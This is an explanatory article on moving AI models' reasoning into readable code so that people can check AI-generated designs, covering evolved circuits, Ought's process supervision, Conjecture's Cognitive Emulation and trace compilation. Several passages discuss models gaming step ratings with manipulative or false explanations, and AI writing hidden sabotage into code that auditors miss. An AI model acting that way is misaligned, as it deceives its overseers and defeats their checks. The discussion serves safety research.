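# Breaking AI thinking into parts that people can understand, so that AI-generated designs can be checked

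## What makes a design checkable by people?

Breaking AI thinking into parts is a strategy for making the work of AI models easier to check. People now often ask a large model for a program, a circuit or a plan and get one that works, but nobody can explain why it works. The strategy starts with the model and then moves its thinking, piece by piece, into parts that people can read and test, until few requests to the model remain. Whether the result deserves more trust depends on what people need in order to check a design, a question engineers were debating well before language models existed.

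A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings nobody understands. A large neural network is a black box for most purposes, even when people can inspect all its numbers, because there are billions of them and reading them explains very little. A *white-box component* is a part that a competent person can read, explain and test, such as a short program, a formula or a table of rules. A *model call* is one request to an AI model, with its input and its output. *Decomposition* means splitting a task into smaller tasks with stated inputs and outputs, and an *interface* is the agreed form of what one part passes to another. A *remaining model call* is one that a system still needs after most of it has become white-box components.

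To check a design, people also need a *specification* to check it against and a *trace* to look at. A specification is a precise statement of what a design must do. For a program that sorts whole numbers, it has two clauses: each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and the output contains exactly the numbers that went in. The second clause is easy to forget, but without it a program that always returns an empty list would count as correct. A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and intermediate results from one run. A trace alone shows what happened on that run, but not why.

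### What there is to check, and how

Suppose a hospital asks a model to write a program that sets the rate of an infusion pump. A checker could examine the program. She could also examine the reasoning behind it, including why the model chose this formula, which patients it assumed, and which alternatives it rejected. Or she could examine the model itself, including how often its programs have been right and what its training rewarded.

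People easily confuse checking a program with checking the reasoning behind it or the model that produced it, but a good result on one is weaker evidence about the others than it seems. A sound program can rest on muddled reasoning, and a model with an excellent record can still produce a bad program. A tidy written rationale may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer, in which case a checker who approves the rationale has not checked the model's actual reasoning.

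Different ways of checking give different kinds of assurance. Testing means running the design on chosen cases and comparing the results with the specification. It takes little effort and works even on black boxes, but detecting rare failures takes many tests. A program that fails on a fraction *p* of inputs will pass *n* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If a program passes a million such tests, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. This applies to future inputs only if they come from the same source as the tests.

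*Formal verification* uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program or design meets its specification. The proof covers every input, but not requirements that the specification leaves out.

Roughly, a person understands a design when she can say what each part does, why the parts together produce the result, and what would change if she altered one of them. Proof and understanding often occur together, but a computer can confirm a proof that no person has read through, and an engineer can understand a bridge without proving a theorem about it.

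People can check the finished program in all of these ways, but for now they can check the model that wrote it mostly by testing. Much of the appeal of moving thinking out of the model and into a program is that people can at least try to read the program or prove things about it.

### Search and design

In *Search versus design*, AI safety writer Alex Flint (2020) explains why a working design can be hard to understand by looking at how people and machines make things. He distinguishes two approaches to engineering. In search, the engineer defines a score, sets up a process that tries many candidates, and keeps the one that scores best. Machine learning and natural selection both work this way. In design, the engineer alternates between *construction*, which means putting available materials together until something works, and *factorization*, which means rearranging the result into pieces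 that she can describe briefly and then stop thinking about.

Once a long function works, programmers routinely take a block of lines that does a single job, move it into its own function and write a sentence above it saying what it does. After that, they need to remember only the sentence. Flint calls such a sentence a *helpful story*, meaning a story about an artifact "that is both simple and accurate". By simple, he means easy for people to understand, which isn't the same as short. His examples are a set of interlinked database tables, which many people grasp quickly because they already have the concepts, and the ring of abstract algebra, which takes few words to define but which most newcomers struggle to understand. A story is accurate if a person can treat the artifact as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised.

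An *abstraction layer* is an artifact together with a helpful story about it. A neural network that distinguishes cats from dogs qualifies, since its story is that a picture goes in and a label with a probability comes out, and a programmer can build on the network knowing only that. But the network is not a *comprehensible artifact*, which Flint defines recursively as an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction joining the parts into the whole. A car is a comprehensible artifact because its engine has a story of its own, and so do the engine's parts.

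The clause about limited construction matters because, however finely an engineer divides a design, something has to connect the pieces, and something at the bottom has to do the actual job. Flint calls this remainder *glue*. Glue has no explanation that would let a reader skip it, so anyone who wants to know how the artifact works has to understand the glue itself. If each layer contains only a small, bounded amount, a reader can work through the whole design without facing more than that amount at once. If one layer contains a large, tangled amount, clear labels on the surrounding parts don't help much. For example, in a system of twenty readable functions that all hand the difficult decision to one model call, the glue is in the model call.

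Flint also warns against dividing a design into parts too early. Software teams sometimes draw up an elaborate set of parts before they have built anything, and the parts turn out wrong because people learn what the materials are like only by building. He ran into a small case of this while writing a script for Google's cloud service. The service returned an error code that by convention means "forbidden", so he spent some time trying to fix his login, but the code actually meant that the project he had asked about didn't exist yet. His explanation was simple but wrong, which he discovered by running the script. People therefore need to test their understanding too, at least to catch the mistaken assumptions they start with.

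Flint uses a deliberately easy problem to show why testing is not enough. Someone needs a program that sorts whole numbers, doesn't know the textbook methods, and must get every case right because lives depend on it. One option is to train a neural network. The training conditions are nearly ideal because correct answers are unambiguous, examples are unlimited, and the range of possible inputs is known. But even if the network passes every test, those tests have a longest list and a largest number, and the results don't show whether the network sorts correctly beyond them. Even within those limits, the tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different lists of ten 32-bit integers.

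The other option is to write an algorithm. For example, an algorithm can sort a list by taking the numbers one at a time and inserting each in order among those already placed. The first number is in order because it is the only one placed. Each insertion keeps the placed numbers in order and loses none of them, so once every number has been inserted, the whole list is in order. This argument is a few lines long and covers lists of any length, including those nobody will test.

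Flint writes that if he had to vouch for the network, he would take it apart. He would study the layers, watch individual integers pass through, and write fragments of pseudocode for larger and larger pieces until he had something he could judge as an algorithm. This is the strategy of moving thinking into readable parts, done by hand after the network is built.

The example is a little contrived. Few sensible systems depend on one component never failing, and Flint doesn't consider that a program of a few lines could check each output against the specification and reject a bad one before it does any damage. The network could then stay a black box. But this works only because the specification for sorting is complete and easy to check on every output, and neither is true for most designs that people worry about. According to Flint, before the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a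 new aircraft, it wants the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works, as well as test flights.

Flint argues that search produces opaque designs because the great majority of programs that would do a given job are a mess, so a process that scores candidates only on doing the job will almost always find a messy one. This seems right as a default but too strong as a law, since natural selection is a search and it produced animals with separate parts, such as hearts and stomachs. Flint grants this, and suggests that the limited capacity of the genome pushes evolution some way towards separate parts. On his view, separate parts are still not enough if nobody has the stories that explain them. Biologists have been working out how trees function for centuries and haven't finished. He would rather develop the artifact and its story together than fit a story on afterwards, a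 preference close to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for models that people can read from the start. He also sees a similarity to *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that hard thinking splits into short, largely independent pieces of work, though his own claim is about the artifact, not the mind that makes it.

### Designs that worked before anyone could explain them

If the counting argument is right, a search that scores only performance should find designs that perform well but that experts can't explain. Searches in electronics have found several.

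The best-known example dates from the 1990s, when Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. Thompson began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a complete wiring for a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Higher-scoring strings left more offspring, with some recombination and an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. While Thompson worked on something else, the process ran for 5,000 generations over two to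 three weeks.

The task was hard because the circuit had no clock or outside components for timing. Each cell on the chip responds within about five billionths of a second, while one tone repeats every tenth of a millisecond and the other every millisecond. Many people had told Thompson it couldn't be done. By around generation 4,100, the output switched between 0 and 5 volts with no visible errors.

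Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding a cell's output constant and seeing whether performance fell. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant wrecked the circuit's behaviour even though no neighbouring cell took its output as an input. Thompson suggested that such cells affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. An engineer simplifying the circuit from its wiring diagram would have deleted them. The diagram is the natural story to tell about a digital chip, but for this circuit it was inaccurate in Flint's sense.

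Passing the tests showed only that the circuit worked under the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures that happened to occur in the laboratory during the experiment, but its output began to waver when the chip was at 23.5 °C or 43 °C. When Thompson loaded the winning design onto a different corner of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7 per cent, and it took another hundred generations of evolution to restore perfect performance. Every candidate had been tested on the same patch of silicon and within the same temperature range, although the scoring rules specified neither.

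Later analysis partly explained how the circuit works. While the input is high, all the feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, and instruments detected no further activity. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output responds correctly to how long the input had been high, so something on the chip was measuring time. Neither simulations nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. The best guess was that charge slowly built up somewhere in the silicon, but this core part of the mechanism remained unexplained. The partial explanation was still useful, because a circuit that returns to the same fixed state on every cycle is very unlikely to start behaving strangely after months of use, and no practical amount of testing could have shown that.

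Radio chips are a more practical case than Thompson's circuit, which never went into a product. Engineers have traditionally built the metal structures on these chips from a few familiar shapes, such as spirals, and adjusted them over weeks of simulation. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton instead used a search that can produce any shape. *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design* (James, 2025) describes how they trained a neural network to predict how a metal pattern will scatter and radiate electromagnetic waves, which takes far less time than a full simulation. An optimizer starts from a random pattern and alters it until the predicted behaviour matches the target. Designing antennas and filters this way took minutes instead of weeks, and the group had the designs manufactured and tested.

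An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), gives measurements for one such chip, an amplifier whose output stage is a "seemingly arbitrary-looking" patch of metal. It covered 30 to 94 GHz, a band slightly wider than its centre frequency. Across that band it delivered roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts at saturation, with an efficiency between 16 and 24.7 per cent. In a 2026 article quoted in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Sengupta wrote that one amplifier's layout resembled a QR code. He told The Engineer, in *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, that with such structures in general, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

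A design can be hard to explain even when no neural network produced it. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a method that uses no neural network or training data, developed at the University of Southern California by the doctoral student Vinay Chenna and his adviser Hossein Hashemi. A program divides the layout into tiny pixels across as many as seven layers of metal and starts from a familiar shape, such as a spiral. It then flips a pixel at random, runs a full physical simulation, and keeps the change only if performance improved, repeating this thousands of times. A single component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts. Tower Semiconductor manufactured the chips by its standard process, and the power amplifiers reached more than 30 per cent efficiency. Chenna and Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly thirty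 years, both say they have no explanation for why the shapes work.

Chenna and Hashemi have no explanation of what each piece of metal does, or how an engineer should change it if the requirements change. But their simulator does predict how each pattern will behave, using known physical laws, and the finished chips work. Thompson was in a worse position, because no simulation could reproduce his circuit.

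The case also shows that being able to check the procedure and its trace does little to make up for an opaque design. A competent programmer could read all of the procedure that produced these chips, and its trace could include every flipped pixel and every simulated score. But for any given pixel, the trace would show only that performance was better with it than without it at the moment the program tried it.

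Not every automated design is strange. *Alpha-RF* (2026) presents a system that lays out radio filters in seconds, where engineers need hours. It reports results comparable or superior to those of experienced engineers, along with "evidence of expert-like design intuitions". Strangeness may also be adjustable. *K-TRAIL* (2026), another paper on automated radio-chip design, cites a 2026 conference paper by Sengupta whose title includes the phrase "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". If designers can choose a more classical style, it would be important to measure how much bandwidth and efficiency they lose by doing so.

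## Who proposed moving the thinking out of the model, and why?

Flint imagined one engineer taking one trained network apart by hand. Between 2022 and 2024, three groups proposed related ideas as general ways of building AI. Ought, a research non-profit, wanted people to train and judge AI systems by the steps the systems take. Conjecture, a London company, wanted engineers to rely as little as possible on computation that nobody understands, and to record where they used it. The researchers Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon wanted language models to write AI systems in ordinary code.

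The proposals differ in how much of the thinking they move out of the model. Ought's proposal lets people read the plan, but a model or a person still carries out each step. Conjecture would turn as many steps as it can into code and mark the others. Segerie and Gédéon want finished systems that contain little or no deep learning.

### Judging the steps instead of the results

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers score a system's final results and adjust its internals in whatever way raises the score. The purest case is *end-to-end training*, in which one model learns to go from raw input to final output with no prescribed intermediate steps. At the other end is *process-based supervision*, which means judging a system by the steps it takes rather than its results.

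A system can have separate parts without having steps that people can judge. MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data, consists of three neural networks. One turns what the program observes into an internal state, another predicts how a move will change that state, and the last estimates the state's value and suggests moves. DeepMind trained all three together to earn rewards, so the internal state need not correspond to anything a player would recognise on a board, even though the predicting network looks like a model of the game on a diagram.

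People often trust a conclusion because of how someone reached it. For example, no record from the time can confirm the age of the first stone tools, so archaeologists estimate it from the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when the layer formed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI on the same basis, and its test case was reviewing scientific literature.

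Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She states the question, searches for studies, and checks whether each one addresses her question, studied people like her, was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She drops the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none pass, she broadens the question and searches again. A supervisor can judge each of these steps without knowing whether iron supplements work. But if a model assesses the risk of bias, the supervisor sees its verdict and perhaps a reason, and still cannot see how the model produced them.

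The proposal depends on factored cognition, which means splitting a long task into short ones that people can judge separately. Ought calls this the fundamental problem in building a process-based system. If people can solve it, they can demonstrate each short task, correct a model's attempts at it, and train the model on those corrections without waiting to see how the whole project turns out. A designer can split the task in advance, or a system can split it as it goes along, because deciding how to split a task is itself a task. Letting the system do this makes the method far easier to scale, but it also means that a model chooses the plan that people read.

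A small change in training can undo the benefit without changing the sequence of steps. A question-answering system might turn a question into a web search, pull passages from the results, and write a summary. If its developers train each part on human examples of that part, its search queries will be the sort a person would write. WebGPT, an OpenAI system, has the same sequence of steps but learned queries that led to highly rated final answers. A supervisor who wants to know why it searched for certain words may find no better explanation than that they raised the rating.

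One of Ought's two arguments for supervising steps is that it works where outcomes are unavailable. Developers can find out within minutes whether a recommendation kept someone watching videos, but they would have to wait decades to score a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. If outcome-based training is the only kind that works, AI will get good at persuasion and engagement well before it gets good at policy or long-range planning. This argument is persuasive as long as the tasks can be split into steps. But without outcomes, people also lose a way to test whether their process is any good, and a forecasting method can satisfy every supervisor for thirty years and still be wrong.

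The other argument for process-based supervision is that it leaves no outcome measure to game. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects we would object to if we understood them", so developers train systems on whether results seem good. It may be easier for a capable enough system to make results seem good by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. Ought argues that people may avoid this if they build each part based on an argument that it will do its job well.

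This is a little too strong, because a supervisor's rating of a step is also a measure that a model can game. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), a critique by an AI safety researcher, predicts that a model trained on such ratings will explain its proposals more and more elaborately, until the explanations become manipulative, or outright false where the auditor can't check them. The researcher still accepts that overselling a step is much less dangerous than seizing money or computers. Rating steps therefore makes the worst forms of gaming less likely but doesn't eliminate gaming.

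The same critique distinguishes two ideas that share a name. It mainly targets the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky's version, which is now also known as MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In this version, a model may think in complete privacy for five hours, as long as it has no access to the internet or to people during that time. It then proposes one action, and a person judges the proposal on its merits. Developers never train the model on what happens after the action, which removes one incentive to seek power in the real world but doesn't make the model's thinking any easier to read. Only Ought's version moves thinking to where people can read it, because it limits how much opaque thinking happens between readable steps.

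The critique's objection to the readable version is that it relies on hope. If a model working on cheaper laser sensors for cars prints a sensible next step, people hope that the step reflects all the thinking that matters. Making each stretch of opaque thinking very short would ease this worry, but according to the critique, the system then probably couldn't do much useful work. Readable steps can also be hard to judge. An AI designing an airplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. That could be the most useful question to ask that day or one of a thousand similar-sounding but pointless ones, and an auditor can't tell which without knowing most of the project.

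In the bolt example, factored cognition fails because the value of the step depends on everything that came before it. Experiments can measure how common such steps are in real work, and intuition is a poor guide. Even by the critique's account, the approach might not have reduced the performance of 2023's AI systems, and might have improved it. The critique predicts a very large reduction only for much more capable systems.

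### Keeping account of what nobody understands

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022. In February 2023 the company announced its main safety proposal, Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), which aimed to build systems whose abilities people can predict and limit. Conjecture thought building these systems would be far simpler than building a general AI whose goals match people's, and a useful step towards doing so.

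A CoEm emulates reasoning rather than neurons. Conjecture wanted systems that are good at chess for the same reasons that people are. It contrasted this with the older idea of simulating a particular person's brain. People might trust such a simulation because they trust the copying process, but the copy would still be a black box. To trust a CoEm, people would have to be able to read the system itself.

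Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how. The term covers most modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Conjecture proposed that engineers use as little Magic as possible and record where and why they used it. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which by default prevents certain memory errors. Programmers must put operations that Rust can't guarantee are safe inside a block marked "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

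The record would be useful even if the amount of Magic never fell, since a reviewer with forty parts and three marked model calls would know where to focus. But the comparison with Rust makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because Rust has a compiler that enforces the boundary and Conjecture described nothing equivalent for reasoning. The text from a marked model call can also influence every unmarked part that reads it.

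Human-like reasoning was supposed to limit the systems in familiar ways. People have long experience of what other people can do, and laws and workplaces assume those abilities. Conjecture's test was therefore that CoEms should be able to replace people in any arrangement without drastically changing how it behaves. A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gave more practical advice. It said developers should train language models for specific tasks, use them sparingly, and build everything else from components. They should avoid unlimited scaling, autonomous agents, large black boxes, and end-to-end optimisation of a system's behaviour. Conjecture accepted that the resulting systems would be less powerful than the superintelligence other companies were pursuing, and intended them to be. It expected the main remaining danger to be misuse by people.

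In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour published the fullest version of the proposal, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, which recast it as software engineering. They use "cognitive software" to mean programs for tasks that a manager could describe to an intern on a sheet of paper, but that programmers can't yet write as ordinary code.

They retell a former employee's story about Oracle's database, whose millions of lines of code supposedly nobody understands. After changing one line, a programmer runs millions of tests over several days, finds that thousands fail, and adjusts obscure settings until they pass. The story is second-hand, but the comparison with neural networks is fair. Oracle's programmers can at least test one part of the database by itself, whereas people who evaluate a neural network mostly have to test the whole thing.

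Leahy and Alfour also want readable systems so that someone can be held to account. If an engineer at Facebook wrote a line of code that reduced the popularity of an ethnic minority's posts by 10 per cent, a court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it. When a trained recommendation system does the same thing, the company can blame the algorithm. This reason for moving decisions into code applies even to systems that pose no catastrophic risk.

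The roadmap has five phases, which overlap in practice. The first is infrastructure. Conjecture had found that its researchers lost more time to databases, logins and servers than to hard ideas, so it built a service called Tactics. A user could write one line asking a language model for something, such as a random fluffy mammal, and Tactics would turn that line into a working web program. Anyone could try Tactics by the end of 2024.

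The second phase is a programming language for combining code with model calls. Conjecture had an early version, CTAC, which borrows from the language mathematicians use to direct Coq, a proof-checking program. In Coq, a single keyword attempts a proof step and restores the earlier state if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar keywords for working with models. One suggestion, "reify", was only an idea in 2024. It would go through the trace of a model's work and distil it into a reusable program, so a single command would move the model's thinking into readable parts.

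In phase three, developers extend what a system can do by adding many small programs, without making the underlying model more powerful. The inspiration was Voyager, in which GPT-4 writes reusable programs to play Minecraft. Small programs are easy to read one at a time, but a growing collection soon accumulates near-duplicates and parts that don't fit together. Leahy and Alfour propose limiting these problems with stricter type systems, measures of code complexity, better debuggers, and people who can step in throughout. Conjecture had built some of the debugging tools for its own use.

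Phase four is for tasks where more small programs don't help and the model itself has to learn something. Developers would add one piece of knowledge at a time, check what the model had inferred from it, and reverse the change if they didn't like the result. At the extreme, they would begin with an "Empty Language Model" that had learned patterns but no facts. They would then know both what the model had been taught and what it had generalised from that, which Leahy and Alfour call *cognitive provenance*. It isn't obvious that patterns and facts can be separated so neatly, since the fact that the past tense of "go" is "went" seems to be a bit of both. Conjecture couldn't afford to train an empty model, and was experimenting with fine-tuning, the further training of existing models. The roadmap reports significant progress on this but gives no results.

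The last phase is Cognitive Emulation proper, in which programs reproduce the way skilled people think. Mathematicians, for example, have many proof-finding techniques that they pass on mostly by word of mouth. A milestone would be to write these techniques down precisely enough for software to reuse them.

Leahy told a reader of the roadmap that he was most confident about the first three phases. By then Conjecture had built a hosting service, an early language and some internal tools, all of which arrange model calls. These may well be necessary, but the line that asks for a fluffy mammal still leaves the entire decision to a model. Leahy acknowledged that computer science can't explain why recognising a dog is so hard to write as code and so easy for a neural network, and he didn't expect an explanation soon. In place of a theory, he suggested, as a rule of thumb, using as much code as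 possible and putting tight limits on the neural parts.

### An AI written in plain code

Segerie and Gédéon's proposal, *constructability*, takes the models out of the finished product. Software teams usually change shared code through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues review and test before accepting. Here, a language model writes the pull requests, and the code they change is itself an AI system. Developers start with a simple system, perhaps including a few small neural networks for narrow jobs. The model proposes a feature or a correction, automated tests run, human and AI reviewers read the change, and the cycle repeats. Each error would lead to an edit that someone could read, instead of a small adjustment to all of a network's weights, as in ordinary training.

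They took encouragement from chess. Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020, had improved by more than 700 points on the Elo rating scale through edits to readable code, while the code stayed about the same length. A player rated 700 points above an opponent can expect to score about 98 per cent of the available points in their games. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, which makes it easy to test whether an edit helped.

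For broader abilities, Segerie and Gédéon offered a rough calculation. A person who learned one new concept every minute for twenty years would know about ten million. If each took ten lines of code, that would come to 100 million lines, about the size of Apple's macOS by their estimate. The calculation assumes that the person learns day and night without sleeping, and that a concept fits in ten lines, which a sceptic would deny. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledged that nobody knew whether plain code could match AlphaZero, or even the early language model GPT-2. Their small prototype, which recognised flowers in photographs, was less accurate than an ordinary trained network.

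Segerie and Gédéon didn't want anyone to trust the model that writes the code, because it would be a product of deep learning. They wanted developers to keep it locked inside the laboratory and release only code that had passed an audit. They pointed to SQLite, a very widely used database with about 590 lines of tests for every line of code, as a standard to aim for. The plan also needs an international agreement that laboratories will keep their most powerful models locked up. Segerie and Gédéon considered their case for safety weaker than their case for feasibility, and their working assumption was that the model would not be deeply deceptive.

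One reader thought auditors would struggle to catch sabotage, and cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The best entries look like honest mistakes, so reviewers would have to stop all bugs to stop all sabotage. The reader suggested very strict coding rules, like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which forbid functions that call themselves and require every loop that is meant to end to have a limit that a tool can confirm. It is unclear whether a very capable AI could be written under such rules.

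Segerie and Gédéon sketched three long-term paths. In one, developers would write many narrow programs that work together, an idea Segerie and Gédéon took from the researcher Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services". A household robot, for example, might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. They judged this path very feasible and very safe, but unstable in the very long run. In another, the "liberation" path, developers would use one generation of language model to write a more capable one in plain code, which would free them from deep learning. Segerie and Gédéon considered this path feasible but unsafe.

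Segerie and Gédéon called the remaining path "guided meditation". Developers would work towards a "progressive deconstruction of GPT-5" over many iterations, with a great deal of human guidance. This is the clearest statement of the strategy of starting with a model that does everything and taking the thinking out of it. They rated it very hard but fairly safe, and gave no procedure. Another reader observed that programmers already do a small version of this whenever they have an AI write a text-matching pattern to replace a trained classifier. That works because such a classifier does one small job, but a general model has no comparable list of jobs to work through.

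### Time, markets and law

Much of the early criticism of Conjecture was that it had published too little detail to evaluate. One reader said that the 2023 proposal sounded like a wish and not a research agenda. Others asked for one example of an experiment that would be part of it. Conjecture had withheld technical details because its competitors were racing to build more powerful AI, and critics wondered why anyone would keep a method of control secret. The roadmap answered part of this criticism by describing actual tools.

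A more serious criticism was that building a system from several parts doesn't make it readable or controllable by default. Someone has to show that a particular arrangement has those properties. Making a system human-like doesn't guarantee that its abilities will be limited either, since a thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would be unlike any group of people. Leahy himself said in an interview that it would be straightforward to make a CoEm superhuman by changing some variables, and that the safety case would then fail. The limits would therefore hold only while the people in charge chose to keep them, which fits Conjecture's admission that the design doesn't prevent misuse.

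Readers of the roadmap also objected that it left the hard part until last, so developers might spend years making weak systems readable without learning anything about systems clever enough to deceive them. Leahy replied that the method would make such problems irrelevant, because people who can predict what a design will do can decline to build one that they can't predict. He also expected that talk of an AI's "goals" would be replaced by more exact questions once people understood the mechanisms, much as a biologist who could build an animal from its cells wouldn't need psychology to describe it. The first reply is better, because the second depends on a science that didn't exist yet. One reader also disagreed with Leahy about what kind of mistake it was to talk about goals.

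In 2023, one sympathetic critic guessed that a project like Conjecture's would take ten to fifteen years, but that mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. He wanted the company to say who would secure the extra time it needed. Conjecture had already conceded that its path was slower. A defender pointed out that a rival project to sequence the human genome started years late with a different technique and finished at about the same time as the original. Others thought Leahy would do more good working on the systems that companies were building, such as language-model agents that follow instructions and leave a readable record of their reasoning.

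Leahy replied to the last group that the most promising plan is the one that would produce a safe system if people carried it out, even if the world is on a different course. He described CoEm as a "grubby engineering compromise" and a way of staying below general AI. He thought no technical work would matter unless something also stopped reckless developers.

End-to-end training creates a similar difficulty inside a single company. Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a process-based system on any one measure by training all its parts together. The parts start as meaningful steps, but as training adjusts them to raise the overall score, they soon stop making sense individually. Ought also admits that in vision and language, systems trained end to end had already beaten the more structured ones.

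Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system could resist this pull. One part would propose changes and give reasons for them, and another would reject any change that left a component without a clear role. A reader asked why the people running the system would adopt this rule when they were under pressure to raise the score. The reader thought modular systems had a better chance of winning on cost. A robotics company could train one general vision network and one general movement network, connect them through a shared description of objects, and reuse both in many products. That is a sound commercial reason to keep the shared description readable, but it doesn't make the networks themselves easier to understand.

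A critic raised the same problem with Leahy, saying that developers often give up readability to gain capability and would probably do so under his approach too. Leahy answered that anyone who did that would no longer be following the approach, which he granted was trivially true. He said the important point was that choosing unreadable capabilities is a political choice, so governments have to deal with it. The critic thought this "a bad place to rely on governance", because the boundary between readable and unreadable systems is fuzzy and the incentive to cross it is huge. Leahy would need readable systems to be roughly competitive and governments to care enough about readability to delay more capable systems.

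The critic seems right about the boundary. A system can do well on any simple count of readable parts even if all of its glue, in Flint's sense, sits in one model call. Ought's self-policing system has the same weakness, and Ought notes that it assumes a fairly sharp line between components with a clear role and components without one. Another reader suggested a rule simple enough for a statute, that an AI may do only what an employer could pay an employee to do. But that rule limits only what a system does, so a complete black box could obey it. A workable law would probably have to require something narrower, such as a record of every remaining model call and the decisions that depend on it.

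Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit whose campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Conjecture's home page, *Redefining AI Safety*, presents Cognitive Emulation as a way of turning experts' workflows into reusable sequences of AI steps. Ought also used its ideas in a product, Elicit, a research assistant for the kind of literature review that Ought had used as its test case.

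## How is one opaque model call broken down step by step?

Segerie and Gédéon's *Constructability* left open how to take a large model apart. Researchers and software engineers have since worked out most of a procedure, usually because they wanted cheaper and more reliable software. They let a model do a whole task, then move its work into code wherever code will do. Put together, their methods form a loop:

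1. Run the whole task as one model call and keep the traces.
2. Look through the traces for sub-tasks that recur.
3. Split the call into those sub-tasks and fix the interface of each one.
4. Choose a sub-task and replace it with a formula, a program or a table, if one exists.
5. Run the old part and the new part on the same inputs and settle every disagreement.
6. Record every remaining model call and the reason it is still there.
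7. Go back to step 4, or to step 2 if there are new traces, and stop when no replacement is worth making.

Suppose an engineering firm uses a model to choose steel beams. One brief asks for a beam that spans 6 m and carries 10 kN per metre, including its own weight. The beam is simply supported, meaning it rests on a support at each end and can rotate freely there. The firm allows a bending stress of up to 165 MPa and a deflection, or sag, of up to 1/360 of the span. It buys IPE sections, a standard European range of I-shaped beams numbered by approximate depth in millimetres. A real design would need other checks, such as shear and sideways buckling, but bending and deflection are enough to show how the loop works.

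### From one call to six

In the first round, an engineer sends the brief to the model and gets back "IPE 270" with a paragraph of reasons. She can check the answer by doing the whole calculation herself, or estimate how often the model is right by trying it on briefs with known answers. She can't tell from the paragraph whether the model calculated anything or just gave a typical depth for beams of this length, so she can check only the result.

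She keeps the trace, but one trace is rarely enough to work from. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) turned an agent's traces into fixed workflows. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. The tasks came from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, and included moving a phone alarm and deleting songs released before a given year. Workflows built from one trace solved only 4 of 10 new alarm tasks and 2 of 10 new song tasks, because a single trace doesn't show which details change between requests. Workflows built from three traces solved all 10 of each. One beam brief has the same limitation, since it doesn't show that 6 m is an input and not a constant. Three traces won't always be enough. The new tasks repeated requests from a small pool and changed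 only the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the workflows would handle unfamiliar kinds of request.

Traces also contain many steps that don't need to be kept. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) examined 56 recurring AppWorld tasks. In the median task, 51.4 per cent of the agent's requests to the apps either looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier request. Some repetition is useful. In one task, the agent searched for songs up to seven times, using a different query each time. It also fetched the same project list twice and never used it. Useful repetition can only be distinguished from waste by comparing the inputs.

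The order of steps can also be misleading. A model might always check bending before deflection, but the deflection check uses nothing from the bending check, so the two can become separate parts. El Yadouni and Li link two steps only when the later one uses a value that must have come from the earlier one. They tested a simple version of this rule on 15,775 known links in artificial travel-planning dialogues. It found 94 per cent of them, and 93 per cent of the links it proposed were real. When every step was assumed to depend on the one just before it, only 58 per cent of the proposed links were real.

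However, much of the rule's success came from guessing that a value came from the most recent step when several earlier steps could have supplied it. When El Yadouni and Li accepted only links with a single possible source, they got almost no false links but found just 7 per cent of the real ones. A person should probably still confirm the important links.

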